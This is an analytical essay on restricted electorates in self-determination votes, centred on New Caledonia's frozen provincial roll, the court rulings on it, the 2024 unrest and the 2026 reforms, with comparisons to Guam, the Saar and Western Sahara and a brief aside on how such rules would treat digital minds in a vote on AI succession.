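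The restricted roll did produce results that the main independence parties accepted, though they lost in both 2018 and 2020. Turpin, in *La consultation relative à l'autodétermination et les élections provinciales en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, notes the paradox that independence supporters were pleased after losing the 2018 vote. They had won 43% on a high turnout, and in 2020 they won almost 47%. Both campaigns were bitter, and the parties had argued for years about whose names were missing from the list, but the main independence parties took part in both referendums. They had boycotted the 1987 referendum, in which anyone with three years' residence could vote.

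The comparison with 1987 favours the frozen roll, but the Accord had also given New Caledonia its own government and the independence parties a share of power. Defeat in 2018 and 2020 was also easier to accept because another referendum could follow within about two years. The third vote should have settled the harder question of whether independence supporters would accept a final defeat on the same roll.

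Independence members of Congress requested that vote in April 2021. The law required France to hold it within eighteen months, by October 2022, and let the French government choose the date after consulting New Caledonia's government. The French government chose 12 December 2021. Covid-19 began to spread through the territory in September, and within weeks it had killed more than 250 people, many of them Kanak. Independence leaders asked for a postponement, saying that families in mourning could not campaign. France refused, the leaders called for the boycott, and they have never recognised the result.

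Independence supporters objected to the date of the 2021 referendum. They had lost in 2018 and 2020 under the same rules for the roll, and they did not ask France to change those rules for 2021. The Accord and the law defined the electorate in minute detail, down to the reasons a voter could be away from home, but left the date of the last vote to France, one of the Accord's three signatories.

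## When courts accept a restricted electorate

On 7 October 1998, a month before the vote to approve the Nouméa Accord, 21 residents excluded by the voting rules asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to cancel the ballot. The judges refused just over three weeks later, according to the Human Rights Committee's account of the case. They held that the restriction had constitutional rank, and that a human rights treaty does not override the constitution inside France. The decision settled whether the restriction was lawful in France, but the residents had to go abroad for a ruling on whether it was fair.

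### Twenty-one residents at the United Nations

The Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, monitors how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It also hears complaints from individuals, but its conclusions, called "views", do not bind states as a court's judgment does. Article 25 of the Covenant gives citizens the right to vote without unreasonable restrictions. The 21 residents argued that the required periods of residence, ten years for the 1998 vote and twenty for the later referendums, were excessive and that the rules discriminated against them.

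The complainants lost in July 2002. The Committee reasoned that the right to vote is not absolute, and that it had to judge each restriction by its purpose and proportionality. It asked whether the voting conditions were objective, whether they were reasonable given a legitimate purpose, and whether their effects were disproportionate.

The residents said the rules favoured the Kanak and the old European families over people from mainland France, Polynesia and Asia. The Committee replied that the ten-year rule for the 1998 vote applied to everyone regardless of origin, and that the residents had not shown how many of the excluded voters belonged to the groups they named. The later referendums were harder to defend on this point, because birth and parentage would also count. But a voter needed to meet only one of the conditions, so a person with no family in the territory could still qualify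 through long residence.

The Committee's reasoning rested mainly on the purpose of the votes. Article 1 of the Covenant gives peoples a right to self-determination. Individuals cannot complain to the Committee under Article 1, but the Committee decided that it could use that article to interpret Article 25. If a vote is meant to let a people choose its political status, a state may reasonably limit the vote to those "concerned" by the territory's future. France had taken the word from its own constitution, under which no cession of territory is valid without the consent of the population concerned.

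This reasoning also limits the decision's scope. In paragraph 13.16, the Committee accepted the conditions only if France applied them "strictly and solely to ballots held in the framework of a self-determination process", so *Gillot* would not support using the same rule to elect a mayor.

On proportionality, the Committee noted that the residents could still vote in French national and municipal elections. It also gave weight to France's calculation that 20 of the 21 would be able to vote by the final referendum, so for most of them the restriction it accepted was a delay. It declined to consider those 20 residents' complaint about the later votes, and reasoned that, for nearly all the residents, missing the 1998 vote had no consequences for the final one.

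The Committee's reasoning depended on who had complained. Sophie Demaret was the exception among the 21 complainants. She was probably the resident who had lived in the territory for only three years and four months in November 1998, which would mean she had arrived about six months too late ever to qualify by residence. The case would have been harder if all 21 had been in her position. France also told the Committee that the 1998 rules excluded only about 7.5% of residents, and that this share would stay about the same unless the population changed greatly. By the 2018 referendum, the rules excluded about 17% of registered voters.

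The residents also objected that the Accord was a bargain in which the two main camps agreed to keep everyone else out of the dispute, and the Committee never fully answered them. France argued that the bargain was a merit because local representatives had freely chosen the rules. The loyalists had a reason to defend recent arrivals, most of whom would probably have voted for their side. Even so, when two rivals agree on a rule, their agreement is better evidence that the rule is fair to them than that it is fair to the people they left out.

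### A ten-year wait to elect a legislature

Bruno Py, the lecturer who had moved to Nouméa in 1995, seemed to have a stronger case because he wanted to vote in elections to Congress. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees free elections to the "legislature", and France argued that Congress did not have enough power to count as one. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. Congress adopts the territory's budget and makes laws on matters such as tax and employment, and people who break those laws can go to prison.

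The Court gives states wide latitude over voting rules, but a restriction must leave the essence of the right intact, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. It accepted France's aim of preventing recent arrivals without strong ties from swaying the results. It was more concerned about the length of the wait, and wrote that the requirement "might appear disproportionate". In an earlier case from Trentino-Alto Adige, a region of northern Italy with protected linguistic minorities, the Convention's supervisory bodies had accepted a requirement of four years' residence for a council elected every five years. A newcomer to New Caledonia had to wait for the equivalent of two full terms of Congress, while living under criminal laws with penalties of up to ten years in prison.

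In January 2005 the Court unanimously upheld the residence rule under Article 56 of the Convention, which lets a state take account of "local requirements" when it applies the Convention in its overseas territories. Under the Court's earlier case law, such a requirement needed positive and conclusive proof, and the judges found it in New Caledonia's history and status. The territory was in a transitional phase in a process of self-determination, and the residence rule had helped to calm a bloody conflict. Having decided the case on this ground, the judges did not examine Py's separate complaint of discrimination.

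Both justifications can expire. An arrangement that has lasted a generation is harder to call transitional. The evidence about the residence rule's effect on the conflict was also thin, because the Court did not try to separate that effect from the effect of the rest of the Accord. Restricting anyone's vote to keep the peace is also uncomfortable, because a group could create that justification by threatening violence. This worry is smaller here because both camps had signed the Accord.

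The date of the judgment matters even more, because in January 2005 French law still treated the provincial roll as a sliding roll, which residents could join after ten years. The Court therefore approved a ten-year wait rather than a permanent exclusion. Marie-Hélène Gillot and another of the UN complainants intervened in Py's case, and France replied that the outcome no longer mattered to them because both had now lived in New Caledonia for more than ten years. Once Parliament froze the roll in 2007, France could not have given the nurse from Lyon the same reply, however long the nurse stayed.

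### Why the Constitutional Council upheld the frozen roll

The freeze came before France's Constitutional Council in 2025. That March, officials in New Caledonia refused to add a man to the provincial roll. He argued that this violated equal and universal suffrage, and that he had to pay taxes set by assemblies he could not help elect. The Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for such disputes, referred his question to the Council in June. The Council had already approved the restriction in 1999, but the Cour de cassation found that two changes justified a new review. Parliament had since frozen the roll, and the share of voters excluded from provincial elections had risen from 7.46% in 1999 to 19.28% in 2023.

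RNZ's *French Constitutional Council upholds 'frozen' electoral list in New Caledonia* (2025) reports that the Council upheld the frozen roll in September. The Council reasoned that parliament had knowingly written this departure from equal and universal suffrage into the constitution in 2007, with no time limit. The Council checks laws against the constitution, and because the constitution itself contained the restriction, it had no higher law to check it against.

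This is a different ground from fairness, and people on both sides can easily read too much into the ruling. The same reasoning would have protected a thirty-year wait if parliament had written one into the constitution. The Council's remarks on fairness lean slightly against the restriction. It acknowledged that exclusion had grown significantly, and suggested that politicians could ease the restriction as part of an agreement on the territory's future political organisation.

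The association behind the challenge said the ruling "lacks courage" and promised to go to the European Court of Human Rights. A senator's statement published by the Sénateurs CRCE (2025), a communist-led group in the upper house, welcomed the ruling and described the restricted electorate as resting on constitutional provisions with no end date and on transitional arrangements that remain in force. That is a fair description of French law, but it would be awkward for a government defending the roll before the European Court, which ruled for France in 2005 partly because the arrangement was provisional.

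French judges will not test the frozen roll against the European Convention themselves. The Cour de cassation (2025) refused to do so in December when it dismissed the man's appeal, giving the same reason the Conseil d'État had given the 21 residents in 1998.

### Guam and the Oklahoma grandfather clause

Guam, a United States territory in the western Pacific, used a different rule to decide who could vote on its status. Its legislature planned a non-binding plebiscite on whether the island should seek independence, statehood or free association, a form of self-government with continuing ties to the United States. Only "Native Inhabitants of Guam" could vote, defined by a law of 2000 as people who had become American citizens through a 1950 act of Congress, and their descendants. Congress replaced the act's citizenship rules in 1952, so this was in effect a frozen roll to which only descendants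 of the original group could be added.

Arnold Davis, a Guam resident who does not belong to the island's indigenous Chamorro people, tried to register, but officials turned him down. He sued in 2011. In *Davis v. Guam*, Judge Marsha Berzon (2019) ruled in his favour for a three-judge panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

The court decided the case under the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids governments to deny citizens the vote because of race. Guam argued that the amendment did not apply, because the plebiscite would change nothing by itself. Officials would only send the result to the President, Congress and the United Nations. Berzon answered that the result would commit Guam's government to a public position, which was enough for the amendment to apply.

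From there Berzon's reasoning differs sharply from the Human Rights Committee's. The Committee asked what the restriction was for and whether it went too far, but under the Fifteenth Amendment no purpose can justify restricting the vote by race. She expressly made no judgment about whether Guam's interest in self-determination was genuine or compelling.

The case therefore depended on whether descent from the citizens of 1950 amounted to race. Berzon accepted that some ancestry rules are not racial. Inheritance laws use descent, for example, and American law treats the status of American Indian tribes as political rather than racial. But descent can be a proxy for race, meaning a criterion so closely tied to race that using it amounts to using race itself. An employer who refuses to hire people with grey hair discriminates by age in the same way.

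The evidence against Guam was strong. In 1950, 98.6% of the people who probably gained citizenship through the act were Chamorro. Earlier Guam laws had used almost the same definition under the name "Chamorro", and the legislature replaced the name a month after the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule in Hawaii.

Guam replied that the rule identified a colonised people by its legal history. Berzon compared this with the 1915 Supreme Court case *Guinn v. United States*. Oklahoma had imposed a literacy test on voters but exempted people entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, and their descendants. The exemption did not mention race, but in 1866 only eight northern states allowed African Americans to vote. The case is especially relevant to the design of frozen rolls because the discrimination lay in the choice of date.

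*Assessing Ancestral Classifications*, a law review article written while the *Davis* appeal was pending, accused Davis and his lawyers of using the language of civil rights to erase the history of colonisation on Guam, and criticised the lower court's opinion for leaving that history out. Berzon did recount it, and she declined to equate Guam's aim with the racial hostility behind laws like Oklahoma's. The criticism still applies to the rule she had to follow, which treats a colonised people trying to decide its own status the same way as a state trying to keep Black citizens from the polls.

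Guam might still have lost under a more flexible test. Travis Crum, writing on the Election Law Blog, noted that only 37.3% of the island's people were Chamorro in 2010, so a minority would have voted on everyone's future. The lower court had also ruled against Guam under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which does allow judges to weigh a law's purpose. It held that all the island's inhabitants had an interest in the result, and suggested that Guam could learn native inhabitants' views through a poll run with its university. France likewise conceded to the Committee in *Gillot* that a vote open only to the Kanak would be inadmissible.

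The clearest difference between the two territories is that New Caledonia's referendum roll admitted some people with no local ancestors. A man who had moved there from Marseille in 1990 could vote in 2018, whereas Davis could have lived on Guam for fifty years without qualifying. An American court might still object to New Caledonia's rule admitting anyone with customary civil status, since most people with that status are Kanak.

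### Five conditions for a restricted electorate

These rulings come from separate bodies of law, and no court has applied all their tests to one electorate. Together they suggest five conditions, which the electorates in these cases meet to very different degrees.

| Condition | Referendum roll | Provincial roll since 2007 | Guam's planned plebiscite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters qualify through real ties to the territory | Yes, through birth, family, status or long residence | Partly, since residence begun after 1998 never counts | Only through citizenship gained in 1950, or descent |
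| The roll serves a single kind of decision | Yes, independence | No, it elects a legislature | Yes, political status |
| The restriction has a limited duration | Yes, at most three referendums | No end date | One plebiscite planned |
| The exclusion is proportionate | About 17% of registered voters in 2018 | 19.28% in 2023 | Probably most residents |
| The rule is not a proxy for a forbidden ground | The Committee found no discrimination | The European Court did not examine this in *Py* | No, a proxy for race |

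Some of these conditions are stricter than others. In *Py*, the European Court upheld a restriction that was not limited to a single kind of decision, though France would not have won without a recent conflict and a special clause for overseas territories. The ban on racial proxies was absolute in *Davis*, while the Human Rights Committee and the European Court judged proportionality case by case and set no maximum share of excluded voters.

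Duration is the hardest condition for a frozen roll to meet if the roll is used for regular elections. The Conseil d'État warned in a December 2023 opinion, which Gosselin quotes, that the restrictions on the provincial electorate would over time have effects beyond what the Accord had required. A roll used for one vote or a short series of votes largely avoids this problem.

A single vote on AI succession would therefore fit the conditions on purpose and duration quite well, but it would fit those on ties and proportionality less well. A roll closed before digital minds existed might exclude most of the minds with a stake in the outcome by the day of the vote, and they would have no equivalent of the twenty-year residence route. Most of the complainants in *Gillot* could also wait for a later referendum, whereas an irreversible decision about succession would leave no later vote.

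The ban on proxies would give digital minds little legal help at present. The law behind these rulings forbids excluding voters because of their race, but it has no such rule for digital minds. A court could therefore find that a government had chosen a cut-off date to exclude every digital mind and still lack the basis the Supreme Court had for striking down Oklahoma's.

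## How the provincial roll aged, and what happened when France tried to reopen it

The provincial roll became harsher as it aged, even though France did not change its rules from 2007 to 2026. In 1998 it excluded mostly recent arrivals. By 2023 it also excluded residents who had lived in New Caledonia for nearly 25 years and adults who had never lived anywhere else.

### Why the excluded share grew

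Under a fixed date, people who move to the territory later join the excluded group as soon as they register on the general roll. Children born in the territory join it when they turn eighteen, if the provincial roll's rule on descent does not cover them. The provincial roll also keeps gaining the children of people who already qualify, so the excluded share rises only when the excluded group grows proportionally faster. From 2007 to 2017, the provincial roll grew by 26% and the number of people left off it by 50%.

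The table uses yearly figures from Gosselin. "Excluded" means French citizens on the general roll who could not vote in provincial elections. The last row combines the final size of the roll, reported by the news site Les Nouvelles calédoniennes in *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026), with an estimate of how many people were still excluded after the natifs joined.

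| Date | Provincial roll | Excluded | Excluded as a share of the general roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 104,078 | 8,868 | 7.9% |
| 1999 | 108,441 | 8,738 | 7.5% |
| 2007 | 126,829 | 18,957 | 13.0% |
| 2011 | 141,764 | 18,029 | 11.3% |
| 2017 | 160,362 | 28,419 | 15.1% |
| 2018 | 167,678 | 41,660 | 19.9% |
| 2023 | 178,374 | 42,595 | 19.3% |
| April 2026 | 181,188 | 37,492 | 17.1% |
| June 2026 | 192,584 | about 27,000 | about 12% |

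The number of excluded voters rose over the long term, but unevenly, because the figures count only people who registered. Three-quarters of the increase between 1999 and 2017 came in the four years when France elected a president: 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017. Newcomers could vote in those elections and probably registered to do so, which added them to the count. In 2018, officials automatically enrolled large numbers of people before the first independence referendum, and the excluded group grew by 13,241. Most of those people must already have been living in New Caledonia.

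The share fell after 2023, before anyone reopened the roll. People left the territory after the riots of May 2024, and the figures suggest most were newcomers. Between 2024 and 2025, the excluded group shrank by 2,945 while the provincial roll gained 694 names.

Some official documents give higher percentages for the excluded voters because they divide the number excluded by the size of the provincial roll instead of the general roll. Metzdorf's figure for 2024 was nearly 24%, and Canayer (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs*, gives 20.69% for 2026.

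The freeze cannot explain the growth before November 2008, because until then a roll with a sliding ten-year residence requirement would have excluded the same arrivals. After that, the frozen roll excluded people whom a sliding roll would have admitted. In 2024 the French government proposed to admit everyone born in New Caledonia and everyone with ten years' residence, and up to 25,841 people would have qualified. Subtracting them from the 42,595 excluded in 2023 leaves 16,754, or 7.6% of the general roll, almost the same share as in 1999. If migration is fairly steady, a sliding roll excludes a fairly steady share of voters, while the number excluded from a frozen roll keeps growing.

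### The Conseil d'État's warning

In November 2023 the French prime minister asked the Conseil d'État, which advises the government as well as judging cases, whether population changes called for changes to the electorate. The request described the aim as modernising the rules to meet elementary democratic requirements. A critical commentary, *Note sur l'avis du Conseil d'État n° 407713 du 7 décembre 2023* (2024), objected that the polite wording hid the blunt question of whether to open the roll to French arrivals with ten years' residence.

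The Conseil d'État replied in its *Avis relatif à la continuité des institutions en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2023) that the rules departed particularly far from equal and universal suffrage, and that the departure could only grow. It called the rules' compatibility with France's treaty obligations "uncertain" because the Nouméa Accord process had ended with the third referendum.

They also pointed out that the roll would eventually be empty, because its rule on descent stopped at the children of the adults of 1998. The youngest people who could vote in November 1998 were born in 1980. A woman born that year turned 45 in 2025, so nearly all the children of mothers who qualified will have come of age by the mid-2040s. Children of older fathers might keep joining the roll for a couple of decades more. After that it could only shrink, until the last voter died some time in the next century. The members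 of the Conseil concluded that the signatories could not have meant the rule to last indefinitely.

That inference seems right, but the problem was still distant in 2023. The roll had grown by about 41% since the freeze, and its growth has only recently stalled. The people already excluded were a more pressing reason for change than the roll's eventual extinction.

The opinion also warned the government that the search for consensus, which successive governments had pursued for twenty-five years, was fundamental to whatever would replace the Accord. It stated that only a constitutional amendment could in principle change the electorate, though parliament might one day soften the worst effects through an organic law. So the government had good legal support for reopening the roll, but less for doing so without the independence parties.

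### The bill for a ten-year sliding roll

The government chose to amend the constitution. In the bill it filed with the Sénat, it argued that the provincial assemblies' terms would expire in May 2024 and that it could postpone the elections only for a limited time. The Conseil d'État noted in its review that the ten-year rule would take effect only if the signatories of the Accord reached no agreement before 1 July.

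Metzdorf (2024), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle portant modification du corps électoral*, presents this condition as proof that the bill left room for a local deal. But under the same condition, loyalists would get the ten-year rule automatically if the talks failed, so they had little reason to settle for less.

Metzdorf argues for reopening the roll because it excluded people who worked, paid taxes and belonged to local associations, some of whom had lived in the territory for as long as 25 years. He says loyalists never agreed to the 2007 freeze. He also points out that the Accord set up institutions for twenty years, that 26 had passed, and that all three referendums had gone against independence. He adds that independence leaders themselves once wanted a sliding ten-year residence rule, when loyalists thought ten years was too long.

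In *Lecture introductive de la situation politique en Kanaky–Nouvelle-Calédonie*, Chauchat (2026) objects to France changing the roll alone, because this showed the Kanak that the Republic would act without them, or even against them. He argues that international law forbids a colonial power to change the make-up of a territory it is decolonising, and that the freeze respected this duty. The Accord also provided that its institutions would stay in place, with no going back, until a referendum approved independence. Chauchat does not defend every exclusion. He writes that independence leaders offered in 2016 to admit all the natifs, and he still considers the offer reasonable.

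The two sides disagree less about the law than they seem to. The Conseil d'État agreed with Chauchat that the 1998 institutions, including the restricted roll, remained in force after the third "No" vote, and with the government that parliament could amend the constitution to change them. The main dispute was whether parliament should do so while one party to the agreement refused. Most independence supporters boycotted the third referendum, which somewhat weakens Metzdorf's appeal to the three "No" votes.

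Parliament had plenty of warning about reopening the roll. In March 2024 a cross-party group of deputies called the change a legal and democratic necessity but advised against making it immediately. Members of the Union Calédonienne, the largest independence party, had told the group that changing the electorate would mean war. French authorities estimated that rival marches in Nouméa in April drew some 40,000 people, about 15% of the territory's population.

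The Senate had passed the bill on 2 April. The National Assembly approved the same text on the night of 14 to 15 May, by 351 votes to 153. The bill still needed a three-fifths majority of both houses sitting together to become law, but they never met to vote on it.

### The unrest of May 2024

Rioting broke out around Nouméa on 13 May, while deputies in Paris were still debating. It began more than a day before the vote, although Canayer writes that the bill's adoption set it off. Protesters blocked roads, and rioters looted and burned shops, factories and cars. Some loyalist residents formed armed groups. France declared a state of emergency, sent in the army, blocked TikTok and built up a force of about 3,000 police and soldiers.

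Most accounts put the death toll at 14, including two gendarmes. Chauchat counts 15, including 12 Kanak. The rioters destroyed about 900 businesses and 200 houses. Estimates of the cost rose from around €1 billion in the first weeks to €2.2 billion and later €3 billion. They probably differ because the early ones came out before the destruction ended, and because some cover mainly wrecked property while others include later losses of trade and income. The €2.2 billion estimate is about €8,000 per inhabitant.

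President Emmanuel Macron flew to Nouméa in the second week and asked local leaders to reach an overall agreement within a month. On 9 June he dissolved the National Assembly for unrelated reasons. The two houses could no longer meet, so he suspended the reform. A new prime minister, Michel Barnier, dropped it in October to avoid further unrest. The curfew lasted until 2 December.

Emmanuel Tjibaou, an independence deputy who leads the Union Calédonienne, later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that parliament's examination of the bill had triggered a popular insurrection, and that caution and dialogue could have prevented it. The researchers Marie Salaün and Benoît Trépied put more weight on inequality, arguing that social conditions led marginalised young people to play a leading part in the unrest. In 2017 Kanak were about eight times less likely than Europeans to have a university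 degree. In 2014 a Senate report found that Kanak made up 95% of the inmates of Nouméa's prison. The nickel industry, which employs about a quarter of the workforce, was also close to collapse.

Inequality helps to explain why so many young people joined the unrest and why they attacked shops, but not why it began when it did. The gaps in schooling and the prison figures were years old, and the referendums of 2018 and 2020 had passed without anything on this scale. The bill explains the timing well, but it cannot be the whole cause, because the unrest continued for months after Macron decided to suspend the bill. Many Kanak presumably found the two grievances hard to separate, since they were poorer than the newcomers and France was about to give the newcomers more say over the institutions meant to correct that.

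### Bougival and the failed reform of 2026

Talks resumed slowly, and on 12 July 2025 delegates from both camps signed an accord with the French government at Bougival, near Paris. The accord would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality, and let everyone who held that nationality vote in provincial elections.

This would have partly restored a sliding roll. The next provincial election would have been open to everyone on either restricted roll, everyone born in New Caledonia and anyone with fifteen years' continuous residence. After that, as Canayer sets out, a newcomer could have applied for the nationality after ten years if they met integration conditions that the territory would set in its basic law. Someone married to or in a civil union with a New Caledonian national could have applied after five years of both union and residence.

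The FLNKS, the main independence coalition, rejected the accord the following month, although its delegates had signed it. Chauchat concludes that without the coalition's consent, the accord was a majority decision driven by Paris rather than a shared agreement. He also points out that New Caledonia could have taken over powers such as defence or justice only with a 64% majority in its Congress, France's agreement and a referendum, which put independence practically out of reach. He objects to the electorate too, because he thinks that admitting long-settled migrants without any control on immigration would revive the old logic of colonial settlement.

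Chauchat also objects that the accord would have given South Province, where loyalists are strongest, five more seats in Congress and taken three from the other two provinces. He says this would have limited any chance of an independence majority, and it probably would have. But South Province had 75% of the population in 2019 and only 59% of the seats, and the change would have raised its share to 66%. The existing distribution protects the independence parties in much the same way as the frozen roll does, and migration towards the capital had been making it less proportional too.

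A supplementary deal in January 2026 did not bring the FLNKS back. The Senate approved a constitutional amendment based on the two texts on 24 February, but on 2 April the National Assembly rejected it through a procedural motion, before debating its contents. Gosselin regretted the vote, but concluded that the local parties had to trust one another again before France tried any lasting reform.

### Why the natifs came first

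By then the provincial elections were almost two years late, and the Constitutional Council had ruled that France could not postpone them past 28 June 2026. On 8 May the prime minister announced that they would take place on 28 June, with two new groups of voters: the natifs, and the spouses and civil partners of people already on the roll.

To enrol the natifs, the government took up an existing bill by Georges Naturel, a senator for New Caledonia. The government chose an organic law because a constitutional amendment had just failed. On 18 May, Congress gave its opinion and the Senate voted, and the National Assembly took up the bill two days later. The Constitutional Council approved the law on 28 May, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). Officials estimated that the law would add 10,575 voters, 4,145 with Kanak customary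 status and 6,430 under ordinary civil law. They enrolled these voters automatically, and Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026) put the final number at 10,519.

The first draft mistakenly required people born in New Caledonia to be on the annex table, which had been closed to new names since 2007, so on a strict reading the clause might have admitted nobody. Loyalist members of Congress raised the problem, and the Senate's law committee replaced the reference to the annex table with one to the general roll.

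Congress backed the bill by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions, and support crossed the usual divide over independence. One independence group, the Union nationale pour l'indépendance, supported it along with several parties opposed to independence or neutral. Les Loyalistes abstained because the bill left out spouses. The group led by the Union Calédonienne voted against it.

That opposition is surprising, since Tjibaou had told deputies only weeks earlier that the FLNKS accepted Naturel's bill. According to Canayer, the group objected to the method, not the idea. Its members wanted any change to the roll to be part of an overall settlement, and thought parliament was rushing. Insisting on this also made tactical sense, because the natifs were the easiest group to admit, and once they had the vote, the loyalists would have one less thing to ask for in a larger bargain.

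Naïma Moutchou, the minister for overseas territories, told deputies that as time passed, some people might come to treat waiting and deadlock as a strategy. A frozen roll encourages this because the side it protects keeps its advantage until the sides reach an agreement. The 2024 bill was meant to reverse the incentive by making the ten-year rule the default, which gave the other side a reason to wait.

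There were far fewer spouses than natifs, between 1,500 and 1,800 with a requirement of five years of marriage or civil partnership, but including them was more contentious. The Senate left them out, partly because of constitutional doubts and partly because there was no time to register them. Philippe Gomès, whose party opposes independence, personally favoured including them but warned Canayer that doing so could provoke "a new insurrection".

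Adding 1,800 people to a roll of 181,000 could hardly change a result, so the objection was not about numbers. Most of the spouses who needed the change had moved to New Caledonia after 1998, and admitting them would have conceded that later arrivals could earn the provincial vote. The natifs did not raise this problem, because they had not moved there and the referendum roll had already accepted people like them.

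The first people France admitted to the roll after nineteen years were those born in New Caledonia who had never qualified under the old rules. Nearly all of them had been too young to vote in 1998. Even people committed to a cut-off date found it hard to justify applying it to someone who had no earlier home. If a roll closed before digital minds existed, every digital mind it excluded would be in the same position, because all of them would have come into being after the date.

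The admission of the natifs also offers some evidence about the causes of the 2024 violence. Gosselin called the territory's economic and social situation catastrophic in May 2026, so the hardship behind the riots had not gone away. Yet parliament widened the roll over the Union Calédonienne's opposition, and no comparable violence followed. A narrower change, which independence leaders had once proposed, was apparently much easier to accept than a general reopening.

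### The election of June 2026 and the suspended talks

The natifs made up about 5% of the roll on 28 June. Turnout was 64%. Loyalist lists won 48% of the vote and independence lists 41%, but the independence parties won two more seats than the loyalists because of how seats in Congress are distributed among the provinces.

The same distribution limited what the natifs could change. La 1ère counted 9,240 of them, or 87%, in South Province, where each seat takes the most votes to win. About 800 lived in the North and 540 in the Loyalty Islands. Éveil Océanien won the remaining four seats and held the balance of power between the two camps. It reached an agreement with the loyalists in July, and its leader, Milakulo Tukumuli, became president of New Caledonia's government.

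Talks on the territory's status have since stopped. According to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes (2026), when Tjibaou questioned Moutchou about independence in late November 2026, she said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume negotiations until Macron's term ends, after the presidential election of spring 2027. She added that this did not mean leaving everything as it was, and mentioned changes to the organic law, the kind of law that had admitted the natifs. About 27,000 French citizens on the general roll still cannot vote for their provincial assembly.

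## Date, ancestry and residence rules in other self-determination votes

New Caledonia's independence parties accepted two defeats on a frozen roll and then rejected a third on the same roll. Other events in the territory make it impossible to tell how much the roll influenced either response. Officials elsewhere have also had to decide which newcomers could vote on sovereignty. They used a fixed date in the Saar, Western Sahara and South Sudan, and birth, parentage and marriage in East Timor. In Scotland and Quebec, people who lived there on the day of the vote could take part, with few other conditions.

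### A treaty date in the Saar

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles placed the Saar, a German coal-mining region on the French border, under the League of Nations for fifteen years and gave France its mines. The inhabitants would then choose between Germany, France and continued League rule. According to *Plebiscite (34 to 40)*, a U.S. State Department historical note on the treaty, anyone over 20 on polling day could vote if they had been resident in the territory on 28 June 1919, the day the treaty was signed.

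The treaty text gives no reason for the date, but it excluded any French workers whom France could have brought in during the fifteen years it was going to own the mines. A miner who moved from Lorraine to Saarbrücken in August 1919 could not vote, even if he never left again, while a neighbour who had moved away to Berlin in 1920 still could.

The rule had no provision for people born after the date, because none of them would be old enough to vote. The oldest were fifteen when the vote took place on 13 January 1935. Holding the vote within a generation avoided the problem New Caledonia later had with the natifs.

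The League also made its list early. A commission finished it in September 1922, when neighbours and employers presumably still remembered who had lived where three years before. The League held the list until July 1934. Even so, officials had to rule on 107,145 claims for correction, about one for every five names on the final register of 539,541. The League had set up eight district tribunals and a supreme plebiscite court in advance.

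About 98% of registered voters voted, and 90.7% of valid votes were for Germany. France and Germany signed an agreement on the mines and railways in February, and Germany took over on 1 March, less than seven weeks after the vote.

The roll settled fairly who could vote, but the campaign was much less fair. Hitler had come to power two years earlier, and German History in Documents and Images' *Ballot for the Saarland Referendum* describes countless Nazi rallies to bring the region "home to the Reich". The League sent 3,300 soldiers and appointed foreigners to preside over the polling stations. One of them, the American professor Pollock (1935), noted in *The Saar Plebiscite* that many ballots marked for Germany also carried the words "gegen Hitler" (against Hitler). These voters apparently wanted to join Germany under a different leader, and even a good roll could not give them that choice.

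### The 1974 census of Western Sahara

Spain withdrew from Western Sahara, a desert territory south of Morocco, in 1976. Morocco gradually took control of most of it and fought the Polisario Front, which wants independence for the indigenous Sahrawi. In 1988 both sides accepted proposals for a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco. The UN planned to base the electoral roll on Spain's last census, taken in 1974, which would have excluded Moroccans who had settled in the territory since then from voting.

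On its own, that census would have produced a frozen roll that officials could check name by name. But many Sahrawi families were nomads, and others had fled the fighting, so someone's absence from the Spanish list proved little. A 1999 United Nations report therefore provided for claims from people who said they were Western Saharans the census had missed.

Both sides knew that these additions could decide the result. According to Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, the UN wanted no more than 100,000 voters, while a Moroccan delegation in 1998 argued for 220,000 to 240,000. Verjee's *Race Against Time* (2010) reports the Sahrawi complaint that 100,000 of the 180,000 applications Morocco submitted came from people living outside the territory. Sahrawis also accused the Moroccan authorities of intimidating the tribal leaders whose job was to verify applicants.

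The UN mission (MINURSO) began identifying voters in August 1994, twenty years after the census. It stopped in May 1996 because the parties could not agree, and resumed in December 1997.

In July 1999 the mission published a first list, which accepted 84,251 of the 147,249 people it had examined. Within six weeks it received 79,000 appeals, about 16,000 more than the number of people it had rejected, so some appeals were presumably attempts to remove others from the list. The second part covered three tribal groupings whose right to take part was in dispute. Of the 51,220 people who came forward, the mission accepted 2,130, or about 4%. A new round of appeals opened in January 2000.

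In total, the mission in Western Sahara had accepted 86,381 people and rejected 112,088. The Saar's appeals system had handled a similar number of claims, but in that case both governments wanted the vote to go ahead. In Western Sahara the parties still disagreed about how appeals should work, and a side that expected to lose could use each appeal to delay the vote.

In 2003 UN envoy James Baker proposed extending the vote beyond the voters MINURSO had identified. After several years of self-government, Western Sahara would hold a referendum open to those voters, refugees on a UN repatriation list and everyone who had lived there continuously since 30 December 1999. This would have moved the effective cut-off date for residents forward by 25 years and admitted many Moroccan settlers. Polisario still accepted the plan, but Morocco refused, mainly because independence would have remained on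 the ballot.

Morocco's refusal suggests that the roll was not the only obstacle. The dispute over tribes and census records was real, but a government unwilling to risk losing has no reason to agree on any list of voters, and Morocco turned down an electorate much more favourable to it than the one it had contested throughout the 1990s.

The Security Council has since moved away from a referendum. In October 2025 it extended the mission for a year and supported negotiations based on Morocco's 2007 plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. A year later the United States proposed a new resolution. *New UN Resolution on Sahara* (Faouzi, 2026), published by a Moroccan outlet, reported that the draft would drop the referendum, make autonomy the only basis for talks and order a census at Tindouf in Algeria, where Sahrawi refugees live in camps.

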